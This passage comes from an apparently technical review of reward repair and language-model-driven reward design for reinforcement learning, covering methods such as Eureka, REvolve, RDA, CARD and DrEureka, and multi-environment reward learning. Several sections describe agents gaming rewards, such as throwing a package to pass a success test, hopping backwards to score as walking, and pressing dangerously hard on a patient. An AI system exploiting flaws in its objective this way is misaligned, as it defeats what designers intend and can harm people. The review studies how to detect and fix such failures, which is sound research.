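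A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the realistic ones, which suggests that it matters more for the reference runs to be different than to be good. The proxy does have to contain some information, because when the researchers replaced the designer's reward with a random neural network, the agent didn't get close to the best performance in the tomato task. The method coped better with an overly harsh proxy that penalised three of the nine tomatoes. It still beat the other repair methods, but it needed more comparisons.

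A program answered all of these questions in place of a person, comparing the runs using the true reward, with random errors that followed the Bradley-Terry model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that so many expert judgements would have been prohibitively expensive. The workload is a little smaller than the table suggests, since the 6,241 comparisons in the pandemic task involve only 79 runs of each policy. An expert could have answered them all by ranking those 158 runs, although each run lasts 192 steps. When the researchers doubled the noise in the tomato task, so that an answer with a 90% chance of being right had only a 75% chance, the method performed worse.

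### Training again and training for longer

McKinney and colleagues found that a learned reward can fail when a new agent trains on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated that test, and their repaired rewards passed. New agents reached nearly the best performance in the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks.

They also trained these agents for longer than any agent had trained during the repair. This improved performance in the pandemic task and did not reduce it in the traffic task. In the glucose task, performance eventually deteriorated, apparently because the longer training exposed faults in the repaired reward. They advise training the final agent for as many steps as the agents trained during the repair. If Knox and colleagues are right, designers usually train the final agent for longer.

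### What the theorems cover

Two theorems support preference-based reward repair, but neither strictly covers the experiments. The first shows that total regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. It assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features. It also requires the algorithm to fall back on comparing another pair of policies if that pair would be much more informative than the trained policy and the reference policy. Finding such a pair is intractable in the larger tasks, so the experiments ran without this fallback. In a separate check on three tiny problems with the fallback on, regret grew more slowly than √T.

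The second theorem shows that, without the fallback, once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. If the policy hasn't changed, the last round of questions already compared it with the reference policy, and the repaired reward is consistent with every answer. The trained policy is the best one for that reward, so the reward can't rank any run of the reference policy higher, and the person can't have preferred the reference policy's runs either.

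This proof requires error-free answers that depend on how much each run loses compared with the best policy, but the simulated answers contained errors and depended on total reward. The guarantee is also modest, particularly if the reference policy acts at random.

### A bounded correction for robots

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, also add a learned correction to an existing reward, mainly so that robots can learn from fewer comparisons. The existing reward can be a designer's best guess, a formula from a language model or a reward inferred from demonstrations. Their version is

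r̂(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a)),

where r₀ is the existing reward, rescaled to a standard size, and r′ is a neural network whose output always lies between −1 and 1.

In two simulated tasks, opening a door lock and pressing a button, robots succeeded at most 60% of the time with the existing rewards alone and 100% of the time with the correction. Starting from an existing reward also reduces the harm from wrong answers. When 10% of the answers in the button task were wrong, a method that learned from comparisons alone succeeded 16.0% of the time, and one that started from a designer's reward succeeded 98.8%. With 15% wrong answers, the figures fell to 2.3% and 46.0%.

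In one test Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the existing reward, r₀, and the robot still learned the task. The network receives r₀ as an input, so it can learn that low values are good. But the correction is bounded between −1 and 1, so it can change the difference in reward between two steps by at most 2. If the existing reward for the worse step is more than 2 above that for the better step, no amount of feedback will reverse their order.

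This is the only reward-repair study described here that used answers from people. Five volunteers compared pairs of animations of a robot opening a window, answering at most 400 questions in total. The robot learned faster with the existing reward than without it. But the screen also showed a total reward for each clip as a guide, so the answers may not have been entirely the volunteers' own judgements.

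Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this method as a baseline, and it did badly in the tomato task. The method compares runs of the current policy with each other, and at first all of those runs head for the sprinkler. The better runs pass more tomatoes on the way, so the system learns to value those few tomatoes, and the agent never explores the rest of the grid. Cao and colleagues' robots probably avoided this problem because their existing rewards led them towards the goal.

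The two methods also distribute corrections differently. Cao and colleagues derive their corrections from a squared penalty that treats increases and decreases alike. In the racing example, applying such a penalty to the total returns would lower looping by 3 and raise finishing by 3, because 3² + 3² is less than the 6² penalty for a single correction of 6. Finishing would then be worth 9, more than the untried shortcut at 8, so the agent would copy the reference policy.

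### Repaired rewards in new environments

Most of these studies never tried a repaired reward in a held-out environment. Gajcin and colleagues evaluated ITERS in the same environments where they collected the feedback, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained their new agents in the same four tasks. The tomato task used a second layout only to train the reference policy. Cao and colleagues moved finished policies from a simulator to a real robot arm, but didn't use the reward to train anything in the new setting. In the hardest task, picking up a block and carrying it to a target, the arm succeeded 95% of the time after 800,000 training steps, versus 0% for one that learned without an existing reward.

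Mechergui and Sreedharan's system handles layouts the user pictured wrongly, but it produces a plan for one layout rather than a reward that could be used in the next. Only Mahmud and colleagues tested corrected rewards in changed layouts. Their results were good, but the features that mattered, such as lava, were already part of the state.

The delivery robot example shows why a held-out test matters. In the first yard, the designer's proxy reward ranks the paved route above the lawn, as she does. Preference-based reward repair would put every such pair in D⁺ and keep the correction close to zero, leaving the grass weight of −3 in place. In the second yard, the proxy ranks the lawn first. A single round of comparisons there could expose the fault, and the system would then lower the reward for crossing that lawn. Whether the correction would also protect a lawn in a third yard depends on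 how the network generalises, which the experiments on preference-based reward repair did not measure.

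## Letting models write, test and revise rewards (2023 to 2026)

The repair methods above start from an existing reward. Since 2023, researchers have also automated the whole cycle of reward design by having a language model write rewards as code and revise the best one after each round. One search can try 80 rewards, whereas the experts in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four each. But the search still picks the reward that does best in the environment used for the search, as judged by whatever method the designer has chosen.

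### One round of Eureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. The model wrote 16 reward functions at a time, partly because some would not run. If each had a 50% chance of failing, all 16 would fail only about once in 65,000 rounds.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows a round from an actual run, with eight candidates instead of 16. The task, from a set of simulated robot-arm tasks called Meta-World, is to press a button.

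1. The language model writes eight reward functions, A to H. Each adds up several parts, such as a reward for reaching the button and a reward for pressing it.
2. All eight pass the check that the code runs.
3. A separate agent trains on each reward for a million steps.
4. Meta-World's own test of success scores the agents. The agent trained on A succeeds 89% of the time, and the one trained on H never does.
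5. Eureka keeps A and discards the rest. It tells the model how each part of A changed during training, and the model uses this to write a revised version.

The report in the last step matters because a success rate doesn't show why an attempt failed. If the reward for reaching rises to its maximum while the reward for pressing stays at zero, the arm is probably hovering over the button. When Ma and colleagues left this report out, the average normalised score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

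Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Most were only weakly correlated with the experts' rewards, and a few that performed much better were negatively correlated. Ma and colleagues trained five new agents on each final reward, so the rewards had to work in a fresh training run. McKinney and colleagues found that learned rewards can fail to do this. But the new agents were trained and tested on the same tasks that Eureka had written the rewards for.

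Eureka also depends on the task's own score, which Ma and colleagues admit may not match what people want. In one experiment, they taught a simulated humanoid to run using a person's written comments in place of the automatic report. It ran a little slower than one trained on Eureka's original best reward, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

### People as judges

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue in *REvolve* that a designer who could write a good scoring function for driving could probably write a good reward too, so they asked people to judge instead. For each generation of 16 rewards, ten people each watched 20 pairs of short videos, chose the better one in each pair, and ticked boxes for what was good or needed improvement. The Elo system, which is used to rate chess players, turned their choices into a score for each reward.

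REvolve also keeps more than one reward. It divides the rewards into groups, and a new reward joins its group if it scores at least the group's average. GPT-4 then writes new rewards by changing one part of an existing reward or combining parts of two.

Seven generations require about 1,400 comparisons. A new set of people then judged the final driving in a simulator. REvolve's car scored 1575, close to a human driver's 1586. A version of Eureka that also used human feedback scored 1499, and a reward designed by experts scored 1397. On the usual Elo scale, REvolve's 76-point lead over Eureka means people would choose its driving about 61% of the time.

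Hazra and colleagues also tested the winning reward in two new driving environments, training a new agent from scratch in each. The first had a different landscape but similar traffic, and the car lasted an average of 1,146 steps out of 1,500. The second had heavier traffic:

| Driver | Score | Steps completed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.75 | 1,000 |
| Agent trained on REvolve's reward | 0.68 | 135 |
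| Agent trained on Eureka's reward | 0.57 | 99 |
| Agent trained on the experts' reward | 0.48 | 71 |

REvolve's reward transferred better than the alternatives, but none of the three rewards produced a car that could cope with the traffic. This is hard to see from the score, a formula the researchers wrote by hand, because it rates a car that lasts for 135 steps close to a person who finishes the drive. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the car's vision system sometimes missed oncoming vehicles, in which case the reward may not have caused the failures. Finding out would require checking whether the reward gave high values to the failed drives.

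People can guide a search with far fewer answers. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a person picks the best and worst of six videos in each of five rounds, or 49 comparisons in total. One task was to make a humanoid jump like a real person. The most common result was a humanoid that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which counts as a jump if the only test is leaving the ground. The volunteer instead chose a humanoid that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. Later versions bent both knees and jumped, and 17 of 20 other people preferred the result to the best jump from a search without feedback.

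People can't judge some behaviour from video. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because viewers couldn't tell whether it was obeying. Volunteers also had to wait several hours between rounds while new agents trained.

### A vision model as judge

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can replace the people watching. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that uses such a model as its judge. In one task, a humanoid must walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target without losing contact. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package instead. The throw passed the task's success test, which checks only where the package ends up.

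RDA splits the instruction into subtasks, films the trained agent and asks the judge to score each subtask from 0 to 1 and give a reason. The reward with the best average wins, and the judge's reasons guide the next revision. In one round, the humanoid leaned its chest on the package to move it. The judge gave it 0.5 for placing both hands on the box, and the model changed the reward for pushing to

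r_push = forward motion × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact).

If the rewards for pushing a box and for hand contact are added, a humanoid that pushes with its chest loses only the contact reward. Multiplying them instead means it earns nothing for moving the box until both hands touch it.

On this task, the agent reached full success early in the search, but its alignment with the instruction was only 0.30 out of 1. Further rounds raised alignment to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Across four humanoid tasks, alignment averaged 0.70 for RDA and 0.47 for Eureka, though Eureka succeeded slightly more often. On 12 shorter tabletop tasks, the alignment scores were closer, at 0.95 for RDA and 0.87 for Eureka.

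These alignment ratings come from GPT-4.1 and not from people. GPT-5 judged the agents during the search, so a mistake that both models make would go unnoticed. Lee and colleagues also evaluated the rewards only on the tasks RDA had written them for.

### Rejecting a reward before training

Most of the cost of these searches lies in training an agent on every candidate. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, try to skip some of that training. Their system, CARD, stores earlier runs and labels them as successes or failures. A revised reward passes if

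min over successes of (return / length) > max over failures of (return / length).

Under CARD's test, the worst successful run should earn more reward per step than the best failed run. The test uses reward per step because successful runs often end early, so comparing totals would favour long failures. In practice, CARD accepts a reward function if it ranks a large enough share of the success-failure pairs correctly. If the function fails, the model rewrites it without training an agent. The first reward function always goes to training because there are no stored runs to test it on yet. On 10 of 12 robot tasks, CARD's reward functions did about as well as expert-designed ones or better.

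The test is only as good as the labels. Suppose CARD has stored three runs of the delivery robot in its first yard and counts every delivery as a success. Ignoring discounting, the returns per step are:

| Stored run | Label | Grass weight −3 | Grass weight −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers along the paving in 10 steps | Success | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Delivers across the lawn in 6 steps | Success | 3.7 | −27.7 |
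| Wanders on the paving for 10 steps | Failure | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The faulty weight of −3 passes, but the true weight of −50 fails because it makes a delivery across the lawn score lower than no delivery. The designer also prefers no delivery to one across the lawn, but the label doesn't capture this because it records only whether the parcel arrived.

Simple checks may also reject very little. During development, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tried checking that each reward function scored an expert policy higher than a random one. The check rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, and the researchers dropped it.

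### Debugging a reward from training statistics

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats a bad reward as a program to debug. It identifies two main faults in rewards that a language model writes in one attempt. One is that the model misunderstands the information the environment provides. The other is "reward flooding", in which small repeated bonuses outweigh the goal, as in Klassen's example of the agent that stepped forward and back.

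The system trains an agent briefly, then applies simple rules to its average reward and success rate. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the system warns the model that the agent may be collecting bonuses without doing the task. If both figures are below 0.1, it warns that the bonuses are too weak. The model then rewrites the reward, up to three times.

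In two grid worlds where the agent has to find a key and open a door, final success rates depended on what the model was told:

| Feedback to the model | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same fixed list of common faults every time | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| A diagnosis based on the training run | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Much of the benefit therefore comes from telling the model which faults are common. The diagnosis adds less, and Wang and colleagues caution against treating it as the only cause of the improvement.

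The rules need a reliable test of success. They raised false alarms in running tasks, which have no such test, and a version based on trends in the return brought no robust improvement. They would also miss the humanoid that throws its package, because its reward and success rate are both high. Wang and colleagues measured success in the last 100 training episodes, so their results don't show how well the repaired rewards work outside training.

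### Comparing the methods

These studies used different language models, tasks and amounts of training, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, puts 14 published methods into one framework. It compares six of them (Eureka, REvolve, RDA, CARD, RF-Agent and R\*) on 21 robot tasks from four benchmarks. CARD trained four agents per search, and the other five methods trained 40.

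REvolve did best on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. The version tested was automated and ranked rewards by the benchmark's success test or the reward supplied with the environment, so the result supports REvolve's search procedure but not its use of human judges. No other method was consistently better than the rest. CARD did worse, but by less than would be expected with a tenth of the training.

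The researchers then tested 30 design choices on nine tasks by adding each to Eureka, RDA or CARD where it applied. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each agent at the point in training where it earned the most from its own reward, instead of at the end
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- letting the model see the last four turns of its work.

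The other 26, including many of the researchers' own ideas, had small or uncertain effects. In a separate test, changing the number of candidates from round to round made little difference when the total stayed the same.

Combining simple choices worked better. The researchers started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four tasks to arrive at ERA-U, which never uses the benchmark score to choose a reward. A second version, ERA-S, replaces the vision judge with the environment's supplied reward or success test. ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, and both kept their places when the researchers excluded every task used in development. Excluding those tasks gives a held-out test of the design method but not of the rewards themselves, because each reward was still scored on the task for which the search had tuned it.

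Another analysis measured how far the generated rewards were from the one supplied with each environment. The measure is unaffected by harmless shaping and is 0 when two rewards have the same best policies. On Meta-World, the distance was about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. More rounds of revision produced rewards that trained better agents but were no closer to the supplied reward, and a smaller distance did not predict a better score. The distances cover only situations that a competent agent reaches, so two rewards that look close may differ everywhere else.

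### High scores and strange behaviour

Two of the researchers then watched 257 clips of trained agents without knowing which method had produced them. They rated whether each agent completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
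|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (care robots) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two lowest correlations have different causes. On Assistax, the raters were too generous because they could see a robot arm reach a patient and hold a plausible position, but often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right place. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark gave too much reward for unnatural movement. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned at least 75% of the reward needed to count as a success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops backwards and one that rocks on the spot. These earned comparable rewards, so the problem lies in the supplied reward and not just in how the agents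 learned.

In the most worrying example, a robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well on the supplied reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

This is a small study, and both raters were authors of the paper. They agreed well on completion (correlation 0.83) but less on naturalness (0.54). A small sample is enough to show that hopping backwards can earn a high score for walking, but it leaves the correlations uncertain. The 95% interval for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76.

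Like people, a vision model has trouble seeing force or contact, and it may have other weaknesses. For poor policies, its completion ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as human ratings were. For high-scoring policies, its ratings were off by about 0.42, compared with 0.23 for people. A search guided by such a model would therefore get less reliable feedback as its agents improved.

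### Rewards for behaviour that people describe

Vision models also had difficulty judging gaits. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) searches for rewards that produce a described movement, such as a four-legged robot trotting or a simulated "ant" creeping like a spider. It keeps every attempt in a tree, with its reward, its trained policy and a vision model's comments on the video. One language model proposes which earlier reward to revise and how, another criticises the proposal, and a third decides.

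Removing the record of past attempts cut the average accuracy of the movements on three tasks from 51% to 11%. People preferred ROOT's behaviour to that of other methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the movement, a negligible advantage at the low end.

For the trot, a panel of three vision models scored two methods almost equally, giving ROOT 4.67 out of 5 and the older Language to Rewards 4.61. On a measure calculated from simulator data, ROOT scored 86.8% and Language to Rewards 9.8%. That measure multiplies survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that the legs moved in the wrong order. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that ratings from vision models alone can't establish correct coordination.

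The next table applies what these studies found to four kinds of failure.

| Failure | Task's own score | Person watching video | Vision model | Stored successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never finishes the task | Yes | Usually | Usually | Only if the reward also misranks stored runs |
| It throws a package it should push | No | Yes | Yes, if the instruction says to push | No, if a throw counts as success |
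| It presses too hard on a patient's arm | Only if the score limits force | Often not | Often not, without force readings | Only if the success label limits force |
| It would cross a lawn in a yard outside the search | No | No | No | No |

### Why a better search can find a worse reward

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that stronger search methods will widen the gap between score and natural behaviour unless the objective or the feedback includes naturalness. The study did not measure this, but a simple calculation shows how it could happen.

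Suppose that one candidate reward in 20 leads to a policy that exploits a flaw in the score and outscores every policy that does not. A search with 8 candidates has a 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34% chance of finding at least one such reward. With 40 candidates, the chance is 87%. If the search finds one, it keeps that reward, and a method like Eureka bases the next round on it.

Random errors in a score do less damage than a flaw that an agent can exploit. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top score among 8 candidates is 2.0 points above the mean, and half of that is error. Among 40 candidates, it is 3.1 points above the mean, and half is still error. The gap between the selected candidate's score and its quality grows from 1.0 to 1.5, but its quality improves by the same amount. Whether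 a larger search helps therefore depends on whether the score's errors are mostly random or include an exploitable flaw.

In RDA, the humanoid's alignment kept rising after it had reached full success, which suggests that a judge that assesses how the robot pushes can counteract the problem. But the search will then favour any behaviour that the judge wrongly rates highly.

### From a simulator to a real robot

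A simulator's score can also favour behaviour that a real robot can't reproduce. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, note that a simulated robot can often score higher by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally. A search on that score therefore tends to drop terms that protect the hardware. Their system adapts Eureka in four steps:

1. The instructions to the language model ask for a reward that also encourages stable, smooth and safe movement.
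2. The system takes the resulting policy and changes one physical property of the simulator at a time, such as friction or the robot's mass, to find the range in which the policy still works.
3. The language model chooses which properties to vary during training, and by how much, within those ranges. It makes 16 proposals.
4. New policies train under each proposal and then run on the real robot.

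On a five-metre track, a four-legged robot with a target speed of 2 metres per second did as follows.

| Reward | Physics varied in training? | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instruction | No | 0.0 |
| DrEureka | No | 1.21 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 proposals | Yes | 1.66 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 proposals | Yes | 1.83 |
| Designed by people | Yes | 1.32 |

The first two rows differ only in the reward, so the safety instruction is what enabled the robot to walk. Varying the physics then made it faster. Without the ranges from the second step, 15 of the 16 policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way, and many immediately tripped the motors' safety cut-off.

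The average result is a fairer guide than the best one, because Ma and colleagues could identify the best policy only by trying them all on the robot. In a second task, a robot hand turned a cube nearly three times as far with the best policy as with the human design. With the average policy, it turned the cube about 1.4 times as far but tended to drop it sooner.

The best walking policy also matched or beat the human design on artificial turf, on an outdoor pavement, and with socks on the robot's feet. In a new task with no human design, a robot balanced on a yoga ball for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory and for over four minutes outdoors.

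This is the strongest evidence here that a policy trained on an automatically written reward can work outside its simulator. ROOT's trotting policy also kept its gait on a real robot. In both cases, though, the researchers transferred a trained policy and did not use the reward to train another one in the new environment. The tests varied the ground more than the things the robot might damage. The pavement was empty, so the test couldn't show how the robot would respond to someone in its way.

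## Why feedback from one environment is not enough (2021 to 2026)

When a reward fails in a new environment, collecting more feedback may add nothing if people give all of it in the same layout. Amin and Singh (2016) made this point about learning a reward by watching an agent, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The true reward stays ambiguous however long one watches the agent in one fixed environment, but watching it in a small number of well-chosen environments reveals as much about the reward as behaviour can. Since 2021, researchers have extended the idea to other kinds of feedback and to testing rewards that a robot has already learned.

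### Each answer removes half of the possible weights

Let Φ be the feature totals of a run and the reward be linear. If a person prefers one run to another and makes no mistakes, the true weights must satisfy

w · (Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected)) ≥ 0.

With two features, every possible w is a point on a plane. The constraint rules out every point on one side of a line through the origin. The weights consistent with all the answers form the feasible reward set. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines this set, for any kind of feedback, as the rewards that every piece of feedback allows. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no answer, so only the direction of w matters. The feasible set is therefore a wedge, and its angle measures how much is still unknown about w.

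This example returns to the delivery robot, whose reward function has one weight for steps and one for squares of grass. The true weights are (−1, −50). The first four answers below come from the yard with the 10-step paved route, and the last comes from the yard with the 30-step route.

| Preferred run (steps, grass) | Rejected run | Difference | Wedge that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paving (10, 0) | Paving with a detour (12, 0) | (−2, 0) | 180° |
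| Paving (10, 0) | Straight across the lawn (6, 4) | (4, −4) | 45° |
| Paving (10, 0) | Cutting a corner (8, 2) | (2, −2) | 45° |
| Straight across the lawn (6, 4) | Weaving across the lawn (8, 6) | (−2, −2) | 45° |
| Paving in the second yard (30, 0) | Straight across the lawn (6, 4) | (24, −4) | 9.5° |

The 45° wedge still contains the faulty weights (−1, −3). The corner-cutting question doesn't narrow the wedge, because both shortcuts in that yard save one step per square of grass, so questions about them give the same line. One answer from the second yard removes almost four fifths of the wedge, including the faulty weights.

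The width of the wedge matters as well as its centre. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) points out that after one lucky answer, the remaining candidates can disagree widely even though their average points in exactly the right direction. It therefore scores a learner by the average of how well each candidate matches the true weights. For candidates spread evenly over a half-plane centred on the truth, that score is 0.64, even though their average direction is exactly right.

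### A weight that no answer can reach

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves that ranking random pairs of runs shrinks the feasible set exponentially with the number of pairs. But ranking every possible pair from those runs may still leave a large set. For example, comparisons in dry yards never constrain the puddle weight.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this. If a second layout can produce a feature difference that no combination of differences from the first layout can reproduce, then some wrong reward fits every possible answer in the first layout but contradicts one in the second. This wrong reward adds a multiple of a vector u to the true weights, where u is the part of the new difference that is at right angles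 to all the old ones. The addition changes nothing in the first layout, because u · ΔΦ = 0 for every difference ΔΦ there, but a large enough multiple with the right sign reverses a preference in the second.

Suppose the true reward is −1 per step and −20 per puddle, and a new yard offers a 12-step dry route or an 8-step route through one puddle. The dry route is worth −12 and the wet one −28, so the designer prefers the dry route by 16 points. Raising the puddle weight by 17, to −3, makes the wet route worth −11, so the altered reward favors it. This altered reward still agrees with any feedback the designer could have given in the dry yards.

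Likewise, if every square of grass also has flowers on it, answers reveal only the sum of the two weights.

The theorem doesn't explain the lawn example, because the first yard varies both steps and grass, so no direction is missing. The wedge stayed wide because nobody asked about a sharp enough trade-off. Someone could have asked people in that yard to compare the lawn route with a run that wanders along the paving for 30 steps before delivering. That run's feature totals are (30, 0), so the answer would have cut the wedge to 9.5° without a second yard. Whether a layout is informative therefore depends partly on the kind of feedback people give in it.

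### Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops

Larian and colleagues treat four kinds of feedback as constraints of the same form.

| Feedback | Preferred run | Rejected run |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The route the person shows | Every other route from the same start |
| Comparison | The run the person picks | The other run |
| Correction | The person's improved version | The robot's original run from the same start |
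| Emergency stop | Standing still from that moment on | Carrying on as the robot intended |

A demonstration gives many constraints at once, while the other kinds of feedback give one each. If the designer drives the robot along the paving in the first yard, that one demonstration gives the whole 45° wedge. More demonstrations there add nothing, because she would always show the same route. She would never demonstrate 30 steps of wandering, so only a comparison can include that run.

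Larian and colleagues measured this for a small grid with two features, drawing 100 random sets of feedback for each number of queries from 1 to 20. One demonstration left a narrow wedge. It took 15 to 20 comparisons to narrow it about as much, and after 20 corrections or emergency stops the wedge was still wide. Stops do worst because each involves only the features along a single run, so repeated stops tend to cut the wedge in similar directions. They counted a full demonstration and a press of the stop button as one query each, which makes demonstrations look better than they should if they take people more effort.

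With unlimited feedback the order changes, and comparisons leave the smallest feasible set, because a person who can compare any two runs can reproduce every constraint that the other three kinds of feedback would give. The set is strictly smaller only if some comparison adds a new constraint. For example, if every run starts from the same place, corrections can cover the same pairs of runs, and comparisons then have no advantage over corrections.

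### Choosing layouts first and questions second

To teach a reward across many layouts, Larian and colleagues propose an algorithm called Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching:

1. List every constraint that any available piece of feedback could produce in any training layout, and remove duplicates.
2. Pick the layout that offers the most constraints not yet covered, and repeat until the chosen layouts cover the whole list.
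3. Within those layouts, pick the piece of feedback that covers the most remaining constraints, and repeat until none remain.
4. Fit a reward to the chosen feedback.

Suppose yard A offers constraints 1 to 4, yard B offers 3 to 5 and yard C offers 5 to 7. The algorithm picks A, then C, and requests no feedback on B.

They tested it on 50 grid worlds and 50 small mazes with lava, holding back 10 of each, and repeated the experiment ten times. The learned rewards had zero regret in the held-out grid worlds with every kind of feedback, and close to zero regret in the lava mazes. Choosing the same amount of feedback at random left some regret in every case. Emergency stops were again the weakest kind of feedback. A map of all 50 lava mazes shows an average regret of 0.188 for stops and zero for the other three kinds.

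The algorithm used an average of 4.3 layouts for demonstrations in the grid worlds and 12.0 for emergency stops in the lava mazes, while random selection used 5.2 and 15.0. Because these numbers are close, the choice of layouts and questions apparently mattered more than the number of layouts. The experiment can't separate the effect of choosing layouts from the effect of choosing questions, because its only baseline picked both at random. It also had no baseline that spent the whole budget in one well-chosen layout.

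Random emergency stops did better than random comparisons in the lava mazes. People would stop a robot just before it enters lava, which shows that the robot should avoid lava, the most important thing for it to learn. Two random runs seldom differ in how much lava they touch, so comparing them usually reveals little about this.

The teacher in these experiments knows the true reward weights, and the algorithm needs those weights to predict her answer to each question before it asks any. A designer who knew the weights could just write down the reward. The results are better read as showing how little feedback would be enough if someone chose it perfectly. The answers were also free of errors, and the features, including contact with lava, were known in advance.

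Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the all-knowing teacher. Their learner keeps a probability for each candidate reward and asks for a demonstration in the environment T that solves

max over T of min over π of E[regret of π in T],

where the expectation runs over the candidates. In other words, it looks for the place where even the best compromise policy would lose most. If grass weights of −3 and −50 are equally likely, that is again the yard with the 30-step paved route. The best compromise there is to stay on the paving, which loses 12 points if the weight is −3 and nothing if it is −50, an average of 6. Unlike choosing by information gain, this ignores uncertainty that could never affect what the robot does. In one of their mazes with three goals, an expert always walks to the nearest goal, so demonstrations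 in that maze never reveal the other two. Moving the walls does.

Some ambiguity about the reward remains no matter how many environments the experts act in. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for whether experts in two environments determine a reward up to a constant. It also proves that no number of experts is enough if part of the state changes regardless of everything else, as the weather does. An expert who likes rain behaves just like one who doesn't, since neither can affect it. This ambiguity is harmless until the reward is deployed in a robot that can affect that part of the state.

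The robot then has to act on whatever feasible set remains. Most methods pick one reward from the set and treat it as the truth, which Lazzati and Metelli criticise because nothing limits the damage if the choice is wrong. They instead choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across the set. Suppose the designer's answers put the grass weight between −61 and −6, with −1 per step, and a new yard has a 100-step paved route. Regret could be as high as 70 points for the paved route and 150 for the lawn, so a robot that must commit to one takes the paved route. The designer can use the 70-point figure to decide whether she needs more feedback before deployment.

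Minimising the largest regret also avoids the problem of where to put the zero point in worst-case planning, but it isn't cautious in the everyday sense. In the earlier lava example, the largest regret is 24 for the dirt route, which could miss treasure, and 16 for the lava route, so this robot would drive into the lava.

### Testing a reward that a robot has already learned

Checking a reward takes less information than learning one. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, published at a conference in 2021, design a kind of driving test. The tester works out which constraints her own reward implies, removes the redundant ones, and checks whether the robot's weights w′ satisfy all the rest:

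ΔΦ · w′ > 0 for every remaining difference ΔΦ.

The inequality has to be strict. With ≥, setting all the weights to zero would satisfy every constraint but give good and bad behaviour the same reward.

If the robot can't report its reward weights, the tester can ask which of two runs it prefers. In a grid world with a goal, ordinary squares and water, two such questions were enough to verify any robot that acts rationally on a linear reward with the same features. One question checked that the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other checked that it would rather walk than enter the water.

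Like feedback from one layout, a test from one layout misses errors that appear only in other layouts. The robot with a grass weight of −3 passes the first yard's test, since (4, −4) · (−1, −3) = 8, but fails the second yard's, since (24, −4) · (−1, −3) = −12. Brown and colleagues suggest combining the constraints from every layout of interest, but leave this to future work.

A tester who can build any environment provably needs only two to check a robot's reward for all environments with the same states. She rescales her own reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In every other state, the robot can stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state or the worst. For a state worth 0.6, the first environment offers a 55% chance of the best state, so the robot should stay. The second offers 65%, so it should gamble. If the robot makes the right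 choice in both, its own rescaled reward for that state is between 0.55 and 0.65. With a discount factor of 0.9, errors of at most 0.05 per state reduce the return by at most 1 point out of a possible 10.

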